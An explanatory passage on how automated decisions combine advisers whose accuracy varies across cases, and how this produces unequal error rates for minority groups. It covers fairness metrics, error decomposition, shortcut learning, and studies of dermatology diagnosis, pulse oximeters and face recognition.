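# Advisers whose accuracy varies from case to case, and the errors this causes for minority groups in automated decisions

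## How automated decisions use advice, and what it means for expertise to be local

Many automated decisions use advice. A hospital's software may combine doctors' opinions with the outputs of diagnostic models before it recommends a treatment, and a social media platform may combine fact-checkers' verdicts with a classifier's score before it labels a post. An adviser (researchers also say "expert") is any person, device or model whose assessment of a case such a system can use. Hardly any adviser is equally accurate on every kind of case. A cardiologist diagnoses chest pain better than skin lesions, and a model may do well on the kinds of photograph common in its training data and badly on others. This variation in accuracy across the range of possible cases is called localized expertise.

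A system that trusts advisers for their average accuracy can miss how that accuracy varies from case to case. An adviser can do poorly on a rare kind of case and still have an excellent average. If those rare cases come mostly from one group of people, that group bears more of the errors. Work on the problem draws on two fields, learning from expert advice and fairness in machine learning, which use different vocabularies.

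### One patient, several advisers

*Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical version of the setting. An online platform presents patients one at a time to a group of medical experts. Each expert looks at the patient's symptoms and medical record and estimates how well each available treatment would work. The platform uses these estimates to choose one treatment, which the patient receives, and records the recovery, side effects and cost before the next patient arrives.

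Number the advisers n = 1 to N and the options k = 1 to K. For every patient the platform then holds a table of scores with N rows and K columns. Here is an invented one, with four advisers and three treatments:

| Adviser | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| General practitioner | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Another general practitioner | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
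| Language model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The aggregation rule turns such a table into one decision, and the choice of rule can change the treatment. Averaging the scores selects treatment 1. A plurality vote, in which each adviser votes for the option it scored highest, selects treatment 2 by three to one. Which is better depends on the patient, since the cardiologist's 0.9 probably deserves most of the weight for a heart problem but not for a rash.

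The input space is the set of all possible cases, each described by features such as age, blood pressure and symptoms. A region is a part of that space, such as all patients over 70 or all patients with chest pain. Expertise is local when an adviser's accuracy differs between regions. A system can respond to these differences only through the features it observes, which make up the expertise context, written z. Abels and colleagues let z be smaller than the full set of features that the advisers see, since a doctor can read free-text notes that would be impractical for an algorithm to process. Suppose the advisers' accuracy depends on skin tone, but z contains neither skin tone nor anything that stands in for it. The system then can't distinguish between two patients who differ only in skin tone, so it has to weight the advisers identically for both.

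Advisers' accuracy can vary from case to case without changing whom to trust. If every adviser does worse on patients over 70 but the best way of combining their advice stays the same, a patient's age is a reason for caution but doesn't help in choosing between advisers. Abels and colleagues therefore define regions so that a single policy, or way of acting on the advice, is best throughout each one. Their algorithm, the expertise tree, learns these regions from past outcomes.

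In large collections of real advisers, different advisers do make errors on different cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform, with the diagnoses of five large language models on the same cases. Four of the five models beat the average physician. Yet when a given model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician still named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. So the adviser with the worse average was the better one on a sizeable set of cases. Those cases may not form regions, because the errors might be scattered so that no feature predicts them, and then no choice of z would help. The study's method did not test this. It gave each model one weight and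 all the physicians a shared one, and used the same weights for every case.

Language models also differ among themselves. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, which *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026)

 has as both its title and its main finding, sums up a difficulty that follows. On machine-learning benchmarks different models excelled at different problems, but teams of models fell short of their best member, and on classic human teamwork tasks they did so even after the researchers revealed who the expert was.

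### Partial feedback and regret

Every case on the Human Diagnosis Project comes with a vetted answer, so anyone can score every adviser on every case. But when a platform chooses a treatment, the only outcome observed is how the patient fared on that treatment, not how the same patient would have fared on the others. Abels and colleagues call this partial feedback. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls it "bandit feedback" and keeps "partial feedback" for cases where some further information arrives, while *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats the two as synonyms. The "bandit" is a slot machine, and a gambler who faces a row of them sees only the payout of the one just played.

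Partial feedback forces a system to explore. As Slivkins points out, an algorithm that always picks option 1 cannot discover that option 2 is better. The original application was medical trials, which aimed to learn which drug works while harming as few patients as possible. Exploration is hardest in small regions. If one patient in a hundred comes from some region, a thousand patients provide ten outcomes there, or about three for each of three treatments. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) cites medical trials in which too little exploration among women often led to significantly worse treatments for them.

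Regret measures how much worse a learning system has done than a stated comparison. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) shows that two common comparisons can give different results. Suppose that, over 1,000 patients, the best treatment for each would have succeeded 900 times, the best single adviser would have succeeded 800 times, and the system succeeded 780 times. The system's regret is 20 against the best adviser and 120 against the best possible choices. The two figures agree only if the best adviser always picks the best option. Otherwise, a system can match its best adviser and still treat many patients badly. It can also beat that adviser by combining several opinions, which the same researchers call collective intelligence.

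Either way, regret is a total, so twenty extra failures count the same whether they are spread evenly across the thousand patients or all fall on the fifty who share a region.

### Rare, under-represented and protected

The word "minority" has more than one meaning. It can mean rare, so that a minority case is one from a region with few examples. It can also mean under-represented, so that a group's share of the data is smaller than its share of the relevant population. For heart trials, Rivera, Magalong and colleagues (2025), in *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023*, divided women's share of the participants by women's share of the people with the disease, and treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of under-representation.

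Under US federal law, protected attributes include age, color, disability, gender identity, national origin, race, religion, sex and sexual orientation, according to *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023). Individual statutes can be narrower. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers health programs, lists race, color, national origin, sex, age and disability, as a notice in the Federal Register (2026) restates. Computer scientists use "protected attribute" more loosely. In *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes a software toolkit, the attributes that count as protected depend on the application. Blum and colleagues give income as an example, though it is on neither legal list.

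Acral melanoma is a skin cancer of the palms, soles and nails. Shah, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *4320 Acral, Head and Neck Melanoma Subtype Classification Performance*, trained a classifier on a public set of 10,008 images, of which 10 showed acral melanomas. The disease makes up a small proportion of melanomas in populations of European descent, but it is the most frequently diagnosed subtype in some countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia, according to the review *Acral lentiginous melanoma*. It also disproportionately affects patients with darker skin, as *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* notes. For a clinic in one of those countries, three problems therefore coincide: the disease is rare in the training data, the clinic's patients are under-represented there, and many of them belong to groups that discrimination law protects. This overlap is only a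 tendency, because light-skinned patients also get acral melanoma and the classifier has just as few examples to go on for them.

Women in heart trials show that being rare, being under-represented and having a protected characteristic are different things. Rivera and colleagues counted 571,641 women among 1,396,104 participants in 1,079 trials, or 41%, so women were not rare. *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials* puts the share at 38.5% in a set of about 1.86 million participants. In trials on coronary heart disease the median ratio was 0.66, so women were under-represented, although those trials still enrolled 48,443 of them. In obesity trials, where sex is also a protected characteristic, the median ratio was 1.44.

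Conversely, a patient with an odd combination of ordinary features may fall in a nearly empty region of the data without belonging to any group named in law. In *Mining the Minoria*, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2024) study hidden groups that are under-represented and badly served. No recorded attribute identifies these groups, sometimes because privacy rules kept the relevant attribute out of the data. An audit that compares only men with women, or one ethnic group with another, can miss them.

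### Error rates by group

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient has a disease. The overall error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong. The false negative rate is the share of ill people whom the system declares healthy, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it declares ill. Each can be worked out separately for every group, and a difference between two groups is a group error gap. The numbers below are again invented:

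| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 500 | 200 |
| Ill people missed | 50 | 84 |
| Healthy people flagged | 50 | 16 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 42% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2% |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 10% |

This system meets the standard of equalized error rates, proposed by Blum and colleagues, which requires the average loss from errors to be the same in each group. (*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) has a similar standard called "equality of accuracy".) It fails equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Equalized odds requires both the false negative rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. This means that once we know whether a person is ill, also knowing their group should not help us predict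 what the system will decide.

The standards diverge because groups differ in how many of their members are ill. If p is the share of a group that is ill, then

overall error rate = p × false negative rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

If both groups have a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 5%, equalized odds holds exactly, but the overall error rate is 22.5% in group A and 12% in group B.

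Blum and colleagues defend equalized error rates for medical settings in which all treatment errors are equally harmful. In the table, if a missed disease does far more harm than a false alarm, group B is getting worse service even though the groups' error rates match at 10%. A loss that counts misses more heavily would reveal this, so the standard's usefulness depends on the choice of loss. Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds on the grounds that it penalizes models that perform well only on the majority, and that a perfectly accurate predictor always satisfies it. They acknowledge that a useless predictor can satisfy it too. For example, a system that declares everybody healthy misses 100% of the ill in every group. Both standards only compare groups with each other, so neither guarantees that anyone gets good decisions.

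When there are several treatments to choose from, nobody sees what the rejected ones would have done. Counting false negatives requires knowing the truth about each person, which this partial feedback doesn't provide. Average outcomes by group are easier to obtain but harder to interpret, because one group may have been sicker to begin with.

### When a gap counts as discriminatory

In what follows, "discriminatory" means that a system makes systematically worse decisions for a group of people, whether or not anyone intends it. High error on a rare kind of case is a fault whoever the patients are, and it becomes discriminatory when the harm persistently falls more on one group than on others. The harm must be persistent because a gap in one month's figures may be chance.

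Legal definitions of discrimination are different, and they vary by jurisdiction. The European Union's race equality directive of 2000 covers indirect as well as direct discrimination. Brightmine's *EU Race Discrimination Directive* explains that an apparently neutral practice can count as indirect discrimination if it puts people of some racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is justified. The closest American concept is disparate impact, which the National Law Review describes as a disproportionate effect even without apparent discriminatory intent. On July 23, 2026, HHS, the US health department, ended liability for disparate impact under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, color and national origin in programs that receive federal money. The department will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence,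 when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. An error gap between ethnic groups could therefore be indirect discrimination in a European hospital, while HHS could have no Title VI case against an American hospital with the same gap unless it had proof of intent.

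## Why an adviser's accuracy changes with the features of a case

Error rates can differ between two groups for different reasons, and a remedy that closes one gap may not narrow another. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a model's error in each group into bias, variance and noise, each with its own typical cause and remedy.

### Bias, variance and noise

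If 30% of the patients with the same recorded features have a disease, the best prediction from those features alone is "healthy", which is wrong for 30% of them. This unavoidable error is the noise. It depends on how well the features distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, not on the model.

Now imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same population and training the same kind of model on each. Chen and colleagues call the majority vote of these models the main prediction. Bias is the error of the main prediction relative to the best possible one. For the patients above it is 0 if most of the models answer "healthy" and 1 if most answer "ill". (This statistical bias has nothing to do with prejudice.) Variance is the share of the models that disagree with the majority. Averaging over everyone in a group gives

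group error = noise + bias + variance,

and the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in the three terms. Yes-or-no decisions need a correction. Where the majority of models misses the best answer, a model that breaks with the majority lands on it, so variance there lowers the error and enters the sum with a minus sign. The noise term needs a similar weight.

A gap in bias arises when a model is too simple to fit both groups. For example, the risk of some disease might rise steadily with blood pressure in young patients but be high at both extremes in old ones. A straight line would then fit only the young patients, and the remedy is a richer model. A gap in variance often means that one group supplied too few examples, so the model depends heavily on which members of that group happened to be in the training set. More examples from that group should help. A gap in noise means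 that the recorded features are less informative about the outcome in one group. A new measurement, such as a blood test, might reduce this gap, but a richer model or more patients can't.

Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns this last kind of gap. If noise differs between two groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it gets additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. This is because a zero gap requires differences in bias and variance that exactly offset the difference in noise, and the best possible classifier has neither bias nor variance. Suppose the noise is 10% in group A and 18% in group B. Someone who wants equal error rates can look for a measurement that makes group B more predictable, or can make the model worse for group A until its error rate there is also 18%. Chen and colleagues think the second option makes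 sense only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more. In intensive care, they would rather pay for data than make the model less accurate.

In practice, it is hard to tell noise from bias. With many features, hardly any two patients are identical, so nobody can look up how often identical patients have different outcomes. Variance is much easier to estimate, because one can retrain the model.

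### Learning curves for a small group

Error usually falls quickly with the first examples and slowly after that. Chen and colleagues model each group's error as

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples from the group, α and β set how large the removable error is and how fast it shrinks, and δ is a floor made up of noise and whatever bias remains with unlimited data. Take α = 3, β = 0.5 and δ = 5% for both groups, so that neither is harder to predict than the other, and let the minority supply a tenth of the data:

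| Total examples | From the majority | From the minority | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 15.0% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 8.2% | 14.5% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 6.0% | 8.0% |

The minority's removable error is three times the majority's in every row, because removable error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, and the majority has nine times as much. The gap still shrinks from 20 points to 2 as both groups' error rates approach the floor. If the minority's floor were 10% instead, the gap would never fall below 5 points.

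Real data fit this picture only some of the time. Chen and colleagues tried three prediction tasks, and the smaller group had a clear disadvantage in only one. That task used 13,244 book reviews from Goodreads, of which 18% were of books by women. A model that predicted the rating from the text had a mean squared error of 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted error floors for the two groups were almost identical, which suggests that noise did not cause the gap. The researchers then kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that towards parity. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's.

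Another model used census records of 32,561 people, a third of them women, to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. Its overall error was higher for men, as was the estimated noise (10% to 19% by one method, against 4% to 7% for women). But the model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Increasing the number of training examples from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap in false negatives by 40%. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data still leaves a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives. The gap in false negatives was much larger among managers and executives, 12% of the sample, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that finer job categories might help there.

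The third task was to predict deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Of five ethnic groups, predictions had the lowest error for the 832 Hispanic patients and the highest for a mixed group of 3,761 "other" patients. The error for the 18,377 white patients was between the two. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups. More notes of the same kind seemed unlikely to reduce this error, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding features such as laboratory results.

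### Retraining the model to expose variance

Anyone with a single dataset can imitate the many training sets by resampling it. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) typically trained 101 models this way and measured self-consistency, the probability that two of the models make the same prediction about a person. If 90 of 100 models predict yes, self-consistency is 0.82. If they split evenly, it is about 0.5, and the person's result depends on which model the developer happened to keep.

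On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. The figures were almost the same for both racial groups. On the census income data, predictions were less consistent for men, so the larger group had both more noise and more variance.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that many published gaps are due to chance. Individual models had very different error rates for each group, but when the researchers combined the votes of many models, most of the gaps nearly vanished, even without any method designed for fairness. Combining votes is an easier way to reduce variance than collecting more data. However, the procedure left the least consistent cases undecided, so the small gaps apply only to people who got a decision. Consistent predictions can also be wrong, and when 101 models agree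 on the same wrong answer, the problem is bias or noise.

### Equal noise, unequal errors

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, prove that measurement error can be harmful in linear regression even when it is the same for everybody, the data are unlimited, and the outcomes are perfectly recorded.

Suppose a university wants to know students' true ability but sees only an exam score, which equals ability plus luck. Luck has the same distribution for every student. Because some of any extreme score is luck, the best-fitting line pulls every prediction towards the overall average. The pull is stronger when luck accounts for more of the variation in scores:

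slope = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of luck).

In Khani and Liang's example, one group has an average ability of 1 and the other an average of 4. The lower-scoring group is twice as large, so the overall average is 2. The variance of ability is 8/3 and that of luck is 1, which makes the slope 8/11. Students in the smaller group get an average prediction of 3.45 instead of their true average of 4, while those in the larger group get 1.27 instead of 1. The smaller group also has the higher mean squared error, 0.90 against 0.64, because the larger group has more weight in the overall average, which moves predictions further from the smaller group's true values.

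The gap consists of noise, plus some bias if a straight line isn't the best possible rule. Variance doesn't contribute because the data are unlimited. Including each student's group in the model makes the average prediction correct in both groups. However, two students from different groups with exactly the same ability then get predictions that differ by 1.8 points on average, because the model gives weight to their groups.

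Khani and Liang added equal noise to the features in three real datasets. Among 20,798 law students, 86% of them white, the noise widened the gap in squared error between racial groups when the model was not given students' race. It did not widen the gap between men and women, whose features were already similar. Adding data from more students wouldn't help, but measuring the same students repeatedly would, since comparing a student's scores shows how much of each is luck.

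### The chest-drain shortcut

A model can also rely on a clue that works for most of its training cases but fails for the rest. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The standard example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. Many of a hospital's archived X-rays of collapsed lungs therefore also show a tube, so a model can score well by detecting tubes. Such a model can miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they have not been treated yet and have no tube.

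Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, measured the effect with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). After training on 24,000 images, their model had an AUC of 0.85 when the ill patients had drains and 0.77 when they had none. On images from a different source, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.66. Training on 24,000 images rather than a sixth as many raised both AUCs on the original source, but narrowed the gap between them only from 0.10 to 0.08.

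Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately made the shortcut stronger. In their training data, three quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and three quarters of the others had none. A standard network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where the drain matched the diagnosis. Where the two conflicted, its AUC was 0.23, much worse than guessing, because every healthy patient in that set had a drain and no ill patient did.

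They explain this through the share of ill patients in each group. If 75% of patients with drains are ill in the training data, and 25% of those without, a well-calibrated model's scores reflect those shares as well as the appearance of the lung. To remove the effect of the shares, one can convert each score to odds, divide by the odds of illness in the patient's group, and convert the result back to a probability. With these shares, a score of 0.6 for a patient with a drain becomes 0.33, and a score of 0.4 for a patient without one becomes 0.67, so their order reverses. Kina and Petersen's version of this correction brought the AUC to 0.73 on both sets of images, raising it on the conflicting images and lowering it on the others. The network had evidently picked up real signs of disease, but its final step had given too much weight to the drain. The test sets held only 100 images, and the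 correction works only if the system has a record of whether each patient has a drain, so the expertise context described in the previous section has to include this.

This error resembles bias in that retraining on more of the same archive repeats it, but a more flexible model would not fix it and might find the tubes even more reliably. The split into three terms is based on the assumption that new patients come from the same population as the training data, where looking for tubes does improve accuracy.

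### Group share and large models

The learning curves above count only a group's own examples, but a model may also learn about women from images of men. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how much examples from one group help a model with another. They took models with some initial training and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a fixed number of examples, varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether all or none of its fine-tuning images were of older patients. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning had included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the initial training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share of the fine-tuning examples.

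How differently the model represented the groups internally did predict how much the mix of groups in the training data affected accuracy. A network turns each image into a list of numbers. If ill patients get similar lists in both groups, and healthy patients do too, then what the model learns from one group also applies to the other. Alloula and colleagues measure the difference on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They prove that if this difference is at most ε and the internal representation stays fixed, changing the mix of groups can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. So with ε = 0.01 and constant overall accuracy, rebalancing could change a group's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

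They then tried two large radiology models, each pretrained on over a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by imaging procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised average subgroup accuracy by about 3 points. This helps in deciding what data to collect, but it is least reliable for the rarest groups, because small samples make two groups look more different than they are. The smallest group in the study had 60 images. A small difference means only that giving a group a larger share of the data won't change its accuracy much, and the model may still serve that group badly.

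Some gaps persist even with balanced data. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small networks on data with controlled mixes of sex and age. Gaps between the sexes came mainly from imbalance, but the models did best on younger patients whatever the mix. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found that chest X-ray models ranked patients about equally well within each racial group, but false positive rates often differed between groups because all groups shared one cutoff score. Pretraining on racially balanced data did not remove this pattern. The researchers suggest examining the cutoff for each group before retraining a model.

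The best evidence on data share in language models concerns whole languages, not groups of people. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its formula for a language's error counts text in that language in full and text in other languages at a discount, and repeated text counts for less each time the model sees it. On new mixtures of languages, the formula explained 82% of the variation in error, compared with 64% for a version that counted only a language's own text. If each majority example in the first row of the earlier table were worth a tenth of a minority example to the minority, the minority would have the equivalent of 190 examples instead of 100, and its error would be 27% instead of 35%. In *ATLAS*, languages that share a script helped each other more, and a few languages, including Urdu and Pashto,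 did worse alongside any of the others. *ATLAS* also found that adding languages hurts large models less than small ones.

Models can also be less accurate on one dialect than another, even though dialects share most of their words and grammar. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave language models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American English. Accuracy was lower in African American English for every model family and size tested, including GPT-5.5. This may be because training on standard English teaches a model less about the dialect than one would expect. When Yang computed how each text would change a model's weights in training, the changes from two versions of the same problem were less alike than those from two unrelated texts in standard English. Yang didn't vary the dialect's share of the training data, so it remains unclear how much a larger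 share would help. But further pretraining narrowed a similar gap in Québec French, according to *DiaLLM* (2026).

### Human advisers

People also judge some cases better than others, and the three terms are a rough guide to why. This is only an analogy, since all the experiments above were on models.

Specialists differ partly in which cases they have seen. A cardiologist has seen thousands of patients with chest pain and few with rashes, so her opinion of a rash may depend on which few she happened to see, which resembles variance. But specialists also gather different information. A dermatologist examines a mole through a magnifying instrument and knows what to ask about it, which lowers the noise. Chen and colleagues' comparison holds the features fixed, so it doesn't directly apply to two doctors who gather different information.

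Limited experience with some patients has a similar effect within a specialty. Suppose some dermatologists trained where nearly everyone had light skin. If they disagree with each other about rashes on dark skin, the problem resembles variance, and more cases should help. If they all look for redness, which is harder to see on dark skin, they will make the same mistake, which is closer to bias. Researchers can't retrain one doctor on 101 resampled sets of patients to find out which it is. The closest they can get is to compare doctors with similar training, who also differ in many other ways. People learn from explanations as well as examples, so one good lesson might help more than a hundred cases, and there is little reason to expect their errors to follow the learning curve above.

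A stereotype is a belief about a group that someone applies to its members. If the belief is false, the errors it causes are systematic and resemble bias. If it is true on average, the person acts like Khani and Liang's model with access to group membership, which uses the group's average to make up for poor information about an individual and so treats equally able people differently. But a regression takes that average from the data, while a person can keep believing a stereotype that the data contradict.

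Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes, fits the three-way split least well. Suppose a doctor decides early on that a young woman's chest pain is anxiety and so doesn't order a heart test. Her error is systematic, like bias, but she has also created noise, because she lacks the test result that would have settled the question. The split also assumes that training examples arrive at random, but her beliefs determine which outcomes she sees. This is partial feedback again, because the doctor may never learn that she was wrong if the patient later has a heart attack and goes to another hospital.

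## Measured differences in the accuracy of human and machine advisers

Researchers have compared the accuracy of doctors on light and dark skin, oxygen sensors across skin tones, face recognition software across regions of birth, and language models across users. Most of these studies score advice against a known answer. Few examine decisions made about real people using that advice, so it is often unclear whether a gap in accuracy left anyone worse off.

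### Doctors diagnosing light and dark skin

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed physicians in 39 countries photographs of skin diseases and asked for up to three possible diagnoses for each. The 364 images covered 46 diseases and were spread almost evenly across skin tones. The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians, who diagnosed about nine images each.

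Dermatologists listed the right disease 38% of the time and primary-care physicians 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on dark skin, but the gap was much larger for some diseases. Dermatologists' first choice was right 20 percentage points less often on dark skin for Lyme disease, whose red bull's-eye rash can look brown, black or purple there, and 18 points less often for atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. The only disease they recognized more often on dark skin was lichen planus, and that difference may be due to chance. Dermatologists looking at dark skin were still far more accurate than primary-care physicians looking at light skin, so a system choosing between the two would do better with the dermatologist whatever the patient's skin tone.

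After each answer, the physicians saw a model's suggestion and could add it to their list, make it their first choice or ignore it. One version of the model was right 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy across skin tones. The researchers made a second version, right 84% of the time, by replacing many of the first version's wrong answers with correct ones. The weaker version raised the share of correct first choices on the eight main diseases from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians. Primary-care physicians improved on both light and dark skin, but they improved more on light skin, which widened the gap by 5 percentage points. Among dermatologists the gap did not change significantly.

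A model that was about equally accurate on all skin tones still made generalists' decisions more unequal. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists may not know which suggestions they can rule out on dark skin. Moving the "make this my first choice" button from the top of the list to the bottom lowered assisted dermatologists' first-choice accuracy by 12 points, more than the average gap between skin tones.

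The physicians also said what they would do next. For cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially fatal cancer, both dermatologists and primary-care physicians chose a biopsy less often when the skin was dark. For atopic dermatitis and pityriasis rosea, which are common and not life-threatening, dermatologists chose a biopsy more often when the skin was dark. Primary-care physicians were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer a dark-skinned patient to a dermatologist, which might correct some of their mistakes. These choices were based on photographs and did not affect any patient's treatment. The study's main weakness is that the physicians had only a single photograph, without the patient's history, better lighting or the chance to ask questions.

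Nobody seems to have repeated Groh and colleagues' test of doctors assisted by a model. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, searched the literature in June 2026 for studies of physicians and medical students. Of the 16 studies they included, only Groh and colleagues' involved such assistance. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three, and not significantly different in two. One of the three studies with higher accuracy on darker skin reported this result in 2025, after a curriculum had greatly increased its share of images of darker skin.

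Only three of the 16 studies looked at misdiagnosis in real clinics. Two found more misdiagnosis among patients with darker skin, and the third, on a form of hair loss, found no racial disparity. Ding and colleagues rate the overall certainty of the evidence as very low. They also note that no study took place where most patients have darker skin, which makes it hard to tell whether errors arise because doctors lack practice or because diseases are harder to see on darker skin.

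Evidence on models working alone is older or more limited. Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and found it less accurate on melanoma in darker skin (*Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*). OpenAI has since released much stronger models. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first AI device for detecting skin cancer in primary care. According to the commentary *Man, Machine, or Both?*, the agency warned at the time that there was little data on how many cancers the device detects in darker skin.

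### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines two wavelengths of light through it, and estimates what percentage of the hemoglobin in the blood is carrying oxygen. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's National Health Service gave these devices to patients at home and told them to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department if it was 92% or lower. Patients therefore acted directly on the device's advice.

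In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five oximeter models from that program on 903 patients in 24 English intensive-care units. They paired 11,018 readings with measurements from blood samples and measured skin tone with an instrument rather than by eye. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin, depending on the device.

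This small shift had a large effect on missed cases. When a patient's true level was 92% or lower, the reading was above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. For example, suppose that readings at a true level of 92% follow a bell curve with an average of 93% and a standard deviation of 2 points. About 31% of them will be above 94%. If the average rises by 1.5 points, about 60% will be.

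False alarms, however, were less common in patients with dark skin. The devices read too low when oxygen levels were high, so the upward shift in readings on dark skin made them more accurate at those levels. As a result, the overall size of the errors had no clear relationship with skin tone. The international standard for oximeters relies on that overall measure, requires data from only ten people, and doesn't mention skin tone. A device could meet it while missing far more cases of low oxygen in patients with dark skin.

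As with the chest X-ray models in the previous section, part of the problem is using a single cutoff for everyone. A higher cutoff for dark skin would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms, and the devices tended to be worse at distinguishing low from normal oxygen in darker skin whatever the cutoff. Miss rates also varied so much between devices that the lowest for dark skin, 7.6%, was well below the highest for light skin, 26.9%, although devices that missed fewer cases generally gave more false alarms.

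Earlier results conflict. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 394 intensive-care patients in which oximeters had more bias on darker skin, and one of 400 hospital patients in which skin tone made no difference. Both relied on subjective judgments of skin tone. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites an older study of patients whose oximeter readings were between 92% and 96%. Their true oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients. Different hardware may close the gap. In the pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a prototype that used lasers instead of LEDs gave almost the same readings for light and dark skin.

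In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance under which manufacturers would test each oximeter on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. A device would pass if its average error differed by no more than 1.5 points across a set range of skin tones. That range is slightly wider than the one between Martin and colleagues' typical light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. In their January 2026 paper, Martin and colleagues object that a 1.5-point difference is as large as the worst they measured, and suggest that stricter limits may be needed.

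Their study could not show harm to patients, because doctors used separate hospital oximeters to make decisions. Its patients were also critically ill, and such patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which increases the effect of skin tone. The gap may therefore be smaller among people at home.

### Face recognition

Face recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. It can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a missed match). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms for both errors. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, compares the results between demographic groups.

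To measure false matches, NIST compares good portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall rate of false matches is 3 in 100,000, then calculates the rate for each combination of five regions, five age groups and two sexes. To measure missed matches, it compares airport immigration photographs with good portraits and reports the results by region of birth.

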